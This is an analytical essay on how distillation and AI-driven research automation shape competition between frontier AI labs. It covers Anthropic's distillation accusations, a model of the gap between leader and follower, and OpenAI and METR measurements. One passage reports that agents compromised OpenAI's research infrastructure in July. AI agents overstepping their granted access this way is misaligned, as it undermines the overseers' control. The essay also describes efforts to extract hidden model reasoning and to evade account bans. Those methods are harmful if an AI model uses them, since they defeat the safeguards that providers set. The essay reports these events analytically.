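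Some labs apparently collected Claude's answers without writing the questions themselves. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers under their own brands and saved the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

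None of the three labs accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Moonshot was drawn into a more public dispute in July, after it released Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

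Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used them in a last round of fine-tuning, or used earlier Claude models. The interval may also have been longer, since Cloutier and colleagues count 114 days from mid-February to Fable's release, which would put the release in early June. In February, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

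Other researchers pointed out that the American government had published no evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). After several American agencies issued a joint warning in September, the ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

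Anthropic's records are good evidence that someone collected Claude's answers on a large scale. The account data make its identification of the labs credible, though outsiders can't check it. The records are much weaker evidence of how much the answers helped. Anthropic claims that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its traffic data do not show how well those labs' models would have done without Claude. Anthropic also competes with these labs and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which the claim would help justify.

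Comparing the models doesn't settle the question either. Researchers have looked for words and phrases that models share, and Epoch AI says the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

A lab can distil a rival's model by accident. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from those answers indirectly. If so, some capability spreads without fraudulent accounts, and a lab can't prevent this by checking who its customers are.

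### Copying a model without learning the method

A lab that trains on the answers of a rival's reasoning model gets examples of successful reasoning, but it doesn't learn how the rival rewarded the model, how it kept training stable or which experiments failed. The models DeepSeek distilled from R1 reasoned well even though DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on them. A company that had only one of these models would still have to develop the reinforcement learning method before it could train a model better than R1.

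The models of rival labs use one software level for both things. To separate them, let M be a lab's method level, meaning the software level it could reach with its own methods alone. The leader, lab 1, relies on its own methods, so its M equals its S. The follower, lab 2, can either use its own methods or copy the leader's model and reach a fraction φ (phi) of the leader's software level:

S_2 = the larger of M_2 and φS_1

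The follower's methods still improve only through research:

dM_2/dt = a R_2^λ M_2^(1−β)

Suppose the follower's methods are a year behind and the software level doubles every three months, so the leader's level is 16 times what the follower could reach alone. If distillation gets the follower to half of the leader's level, the capability lead falls from 16x to 2x. On a benchmark, the follower now appears to be three months behind.

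Then the leader stops selling its model. The follower keeps the model it has copied, but needs nine months of research before its own methods can produce one as good. By then the leader has improved another eightfold, and the capability lead is 16x again. The follower's methods were a year behind throughout, but the benchmark didn't show it.

This example exaggerates the setback, because it assumes that the follower can't improve the copied model and learns nothing about methods from it. In practice, a lab can train the copy further with reinforcement learning, and the teacher model's reasoning may reveal something about what the rival rewarded. But the example shows why a short lag between released models may be a poor guide to how a follower would do without a leader to copy.

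The result changes if the copied model can do AI research. The follower's research effort then depends on the level it has copied, not on its own methods. In the example, its AI researchers start at half the level of the leader's, but their work is easier because the follower hasn't found many ideas that the leader found long ago. With r at 1, an exponent of 0.3 on research effort and equal numbers of chips, the follower's methods would at first improve about 1.9 times as fast as the leader's. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the follower's methods would improve only 0.94 times as fast, so it would not catch up in methods even with a good copy.

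The labs that Anthropic accused mostly sought abilities useful in AI research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's requests concentrated on software engineering, long tasks and kernels (the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently). It is much less certain that a student model also acquires research taste. The value of a good choice of experiment may become clear only weeks later, so good choices are harder to filter for than correct answers to mathematics problems.

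A follower can also use the leader's model for research without copying it. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) and to study network designs. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. In the equation, this raises R_2 directly, but only while the follower has access. Any improvements to the follower's methods remain after the access ends.

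### What the leader can withhold

The leader can make copying harder by hiding its model's reasoning. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model. Anthropic describes a lab that tried more than 12,000 ways to obtain the full reasoning and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Even when the reasoning stays hidden, a follower can use the final answers to check its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but it then has to pay for the chips and develop the software to run the reinforcement learning.

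Epoch AI doubts that distillation could replace large-scale reinforcement learning. Citing Lambert, it argues that a model usually needs such training of its own to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

Anthropic's countermeasures have had mixed results. When it banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group. Zhipu AI gave up copying Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's safeguards made the answers less useful, but turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab's leading model. A follower can choose whichever strong model has the weakest protection, so one lab's precautions do little unless its competitors take similar ones.

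How much copying narrows the gap also depends on whether the copied skills carry over to other work. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to how easily developers can train for public tests. Anthropic, however, reports that in its own experiments distillation improved abilities in biology and hacking even when the training examples contained little about either. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

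The most reliable way for a lab to protect a model from distillation is not to sell it. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. A follower can copy only the models it can access, so distillation limits the leader's advantage to the gap between its internal model and its best available one, plus whatever the copy loses. If a lab kept its best model to itself for three months while software doubled every 11 days, even a perfect copy of its public model would leave the follower 256x behind.

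A lab that needs revenue to buy chips has a strong reason to sell access to its model, even though rivals can then use distillation to copy some of what the lab has achieved. That reason is weaker if the model is worth more for research inside the lab than as a product.

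## Early evidence from labs that automate their research

A lab has less reason to sell its best model if that model greatly speeds up its own research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of their research they hand to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents now do much of the daily work at both labs, but it is harder to tell from the figures whether either lab is gaining more knowledge that its rivals lack.

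### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report with the same main title on 18 November. The table gives success rates from the November report, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises. An agent succeeds only if it completes the task without human intervention.

| Task that a researcher gave to an agent | Estimated success rate | Period |
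|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23%, then 46% | March, then October 2026 |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13%, then 35% | March, then October 2026 |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% | 1 August to 18 October 2026 |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% | 1 August to 18 October 2026 |

In September, OpenAI explained that it had used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded on tasks whose real outcome OpenAI could establish. It left out uncertain cases and measured difficulty by estimating how long each task would have taken a person. It used an updated method for the November comparison.

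If the updated method also leaves out uncertain cases, the true success rate could be quite different from the reported one. For example, if OpenAI can establish the outcome of 60 tasks out of 100, and agents succeed at 46% of those, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. The tasks with unclear outcomes may also be the ones that need the most judgement, such as working out whether a surprising result is real.

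OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents do well, the success rate would have risen even without better agents. If they started delegating harder tasks of the same length, agents improved more than the success rate indicates.

Researchers at OpenAI are using agents much more. At list prices, the median researcher used just over $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth a day in October. Emberson fitted trends to these data for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the growth may come from a switch to more expensive models. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

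### From finished tasks to faster discovery

An agent that finishes a task saves a researcher perhaps only a little time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour whether or not the agent succeeded. If agents succeed 23% of the time, delegating saves an average of 6% of the time the researcher would spend on these tasks. If they succeed 46% of the time, it saves 29%. At that higher rate, if such tasks fill half the working week, the researcher gets through 17% more work. With the exponent of 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden apply to extra research labour, progress is only 5% faster.

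This leaves out work that nobody would have done without agents. At the other extreme, if every agent workday were as useful as a human one, OpenAI would have 6.7 times as much research labour and, with the same exponent, progress would be 1.8 times as fast. But the agents' running time includes failed attempts, and OpenAI's researchers complain of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent activity. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining tasks and the supply of chips limit the pace of research. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025.

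A staff survey gives another rough estimate. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. If the team would do as well after either cut as it would at full strength without agents, the headcount answer implies that agents make progress about 17% faster, again with an exponent of 0.3 on headcount. The computing answer implies 20%, if research output rises with the square root of chips, as in Gan's models.

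The close agreement may be luck, since the exponents are guesses and the question was hypothetical. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey in a risk report, objecting to the survey's sample size and wording. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Agents can also finish more tasks without having better ideas. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. In interviews for the November report, staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. These are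 a few recollections rather than a count, but if agents supply more of the ideas, a lab's private knowledge could grow much faster than its staff.

New ideas also need checking. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. An error in a training method could take longer to find if it shows up only in large experiments.

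### What METR measured at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

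Anthropic built this index from about 15,000 tasks found in work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. The index is a share of all research work, weighted by the time people would spend on it, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

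Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

A better measure of progress is how quickly the models themselves improve. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

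METR guesses that AI caused most of this acceleration, perhaps about 80%. AI's contribution would then be a speed-up of about 1.7x, well above the 1.2x implied by OpenAI's staff survey. The two estimates may differ because they cover different labs, or because researchers underestimate how much agents help them. The index also measures progress on well-specified tasks, where agents can practise against clear answers. Without a comparison group, METR could not cleanly separate the effect of agents from the effects of more chips or better human ideas.

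### A faster lab is not necessarily further ahead

METR repeated its calculation with models from all developers and found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. This might mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the others. If all labs had once moved at the same speed, and Anthropic now moved at 1.9 times that speed while a rival moved at 1.4 times, Anthropic would gain about four months on the rival in a year.

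METR offers two other explanations. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A lab that started behind and caught up would also have risen faster than the field without taking the lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also automating at about the same time. If two labs keep their ideas private and each speeds up when it reaches the same level of capability, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, but its capability lead grows. If software progress became 1.9 times as fast at both labs, a three-month lead that used to correspond to a 2x capability lead would correspond to 3.7x.

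If a lab's time lead grows, rivals should eventually take longer to match its released models, but that has not clearly happened. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models were three months behind in early December 2026, the same as Epoch AI's average for 2023 to October 2025, though the two use different indexes. The gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still be growing, especially between their unreleased models.

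Outsiders have little chance of measuring those gaps. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

If that is right, labs now have secrets about how to automate research as well as how to train models. A rival might learn from them which tasks to delegate, how to check the results or how much to spend on agents. The redactions show that Anthropic thinks this knowledge would help a competitor, but they don't prove that automation has made labs more secretive, because labs were already withholding training methods in 2023.

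Anthropic's public and private estimates also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The difference between the estimates is small, but a rival or regulator who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was.

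### What researchers expect labs to keep inside

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about where automation would lead for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025, before the labs published any of these figures. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. The others came mostly from universities and other companies.

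Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. Four expected a public release, and the other six thought it would depend on the company or on government action, or that labs would sell weaker versions. In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of the 25 expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. This higher figure may include some people who expected labs to sell weaker versions, because the abstract's wording is broader.

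In 12 interviews, researchers argued that releasing such a model would help competitors. In 10, they pointed out that chips serving customers can't be used for research at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A lab would then keep the chips for itself unless customers paid more than $1 million to use them. But the value of extra research labour falls as a lab adds more of it. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress only 23% faster, so selling to customers could eventually become more profitable.

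Researchers in another 10 interviews thought that the need for revenue and investment would push labs to release their models anyway. Three people doubted that labs could keep an advantage, because employees leave, spies steal information, and others make the same discoveries. Six worried about concentrated power, since the first lab to automate its research might improve too fast for anyone else to catch up. That would happen only if rivals automated much later than their original lag behind the leader implies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both automated a great deal of their research within the same year.

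Field and colleagues invited 182 people, not chosen at random, and these numbers describe the small group who were willing to talk. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts into positions such as "expects internal". The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many held each position. They also go beyond earlier interviews by Owen, with eight researchers, and by Leibowich and colleagues, with five, which were mainly about bottlenecks and when AI might overcome them.

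### How automation could slow leaks

Secrets might last longer if fewer people know them. In an earlier example, cutting the number of researchers who knew a secret from 20 to 5 raised the average time before one of them joined a rival from 6 months to 24. Agents could allow such cuts by doing the work of the other 15. A lab that produced as much research as before with fewer people working on each important method would be evidence for this.

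OpenAI has not reported that. People there still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, so they know the most valuable secrets. But some of its technical knowledge seems to be moving from people to agents. Researchers now ask fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Attendance has fallen at the office hours where several teams used to help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

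An engineer who never has to learn how the infrastructure works can't explain it to a new employer. But an agent that answers questions about any part of the lab's systems could let one employee learn more than before, including about other teams' work. So whether using agents slows leaks depends partly on what the lab lets each employee's agents read.

Labs could also use a stronger model for research than the one they sell. Customers, and rivals posing as customers, could not then use the lab's best model. A growing gap between internal and public models, in ability or in time, would support this argument. There are examples of models that labs have held back, but no one has measured a trend in the gap. OpenAI's October mathematics results came from an internal model, and Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. But both companies still sell very capable models,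 and a lab may hold a model back because it is dangerous or too expensive to serve, rather than to keep it from rivals.

On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI also required its own researchers to run the model in more secure environments. The number of chips used for Astra-class models in one set of training work fell by 59% over the following week, though researchers moved most of that capacity to other models. Tighter security may therefore slow both leaks and research on the lab's best model.

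Another possible advantage is a complete record of experiments. Agents can log the code, settings and results of everything they try, including the failures that people rarely write up. Suppose a researcher who leaves for a rival remembers 20 useful results. That is 20% of the total if the team has run 100 experiments, but only 0.2% if agents have run 10,000, and the lab's own agents can search all of them. Those 20 might be the most important results, so the rival may miss less than these percentages imply.

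In Anthropic's automation index, Claude worked through thousands of tasks drawn from internal documents, which shows that a lab can search its records in this way. Testing the argument would require comparing two copies of the same model, one with access to a lab's past experiments and one without. If the copy with access chose much better experiments, the records would be a real advantage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a test.

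### How automation could speed leaks

Agents can also help a rival work out what a leader has done. In the earlier example of ten research directions, a lab that tests one a month in random order needs 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. With enough agents and chips to test all ten at once, it needs one month. Rivals could start from a paper, a product or a remark in an announcement, and have agents write and test many possible versions of the method.

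If AI agents were already making it much easier for labs to copy each other, rivals would be reproducing new training methods sooner, and agents would be doing much of the work. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they had a complete proof to start from. Open-weight models have trailed the leading models by a roughly constant lag, which gives no sign that copying has sped up, although faster copying could be offsetting faster progress by the leaders.

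OpenAI's success rates suggest that agents would help more with some parts of this work than with others. Agents are good at watching a training run for problems but succeed at only a quarter of tasks that involve writing code to run and serve models. So a rival that has worked out the main idea may still need its own engineers to implement it efficiently on the rival's chips.

Theft could also become much more damaging. A model trained on a lab's code and past experiments might carry much of what the lab has learned, and a thief with enough chips could run many copies of it. The clearest evidence would be a rival whose research sped up after it obtained a leading lab's weights, but no such case is publicly known. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down a service used for training and restored it with more restrictions. The incident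 revealed a weakness in OpenAI's security, but it did not show that anyone had taken the lab's weights.

The simplest way for a rival to get automated researchers is to buy access to another lab's model. If Anthropic is right that Alibaba and SenseTime used Claude in their own research, this has already happened, and those labs gained research labour from a competitor without learning how it trained the model.

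A rival with 1,000 researchers would have to spend $600 million a year to match OpenAI's use of agents, at $2,400 per researcher per day for 250 working days. It also wouldn't get the internal models or past experiments of the company selling the agents. But if that company's public model is nearly as good at research as its internal one, its customers can speed up their research almost as much as it does, as long as they have the chips to test what the agents suggest.
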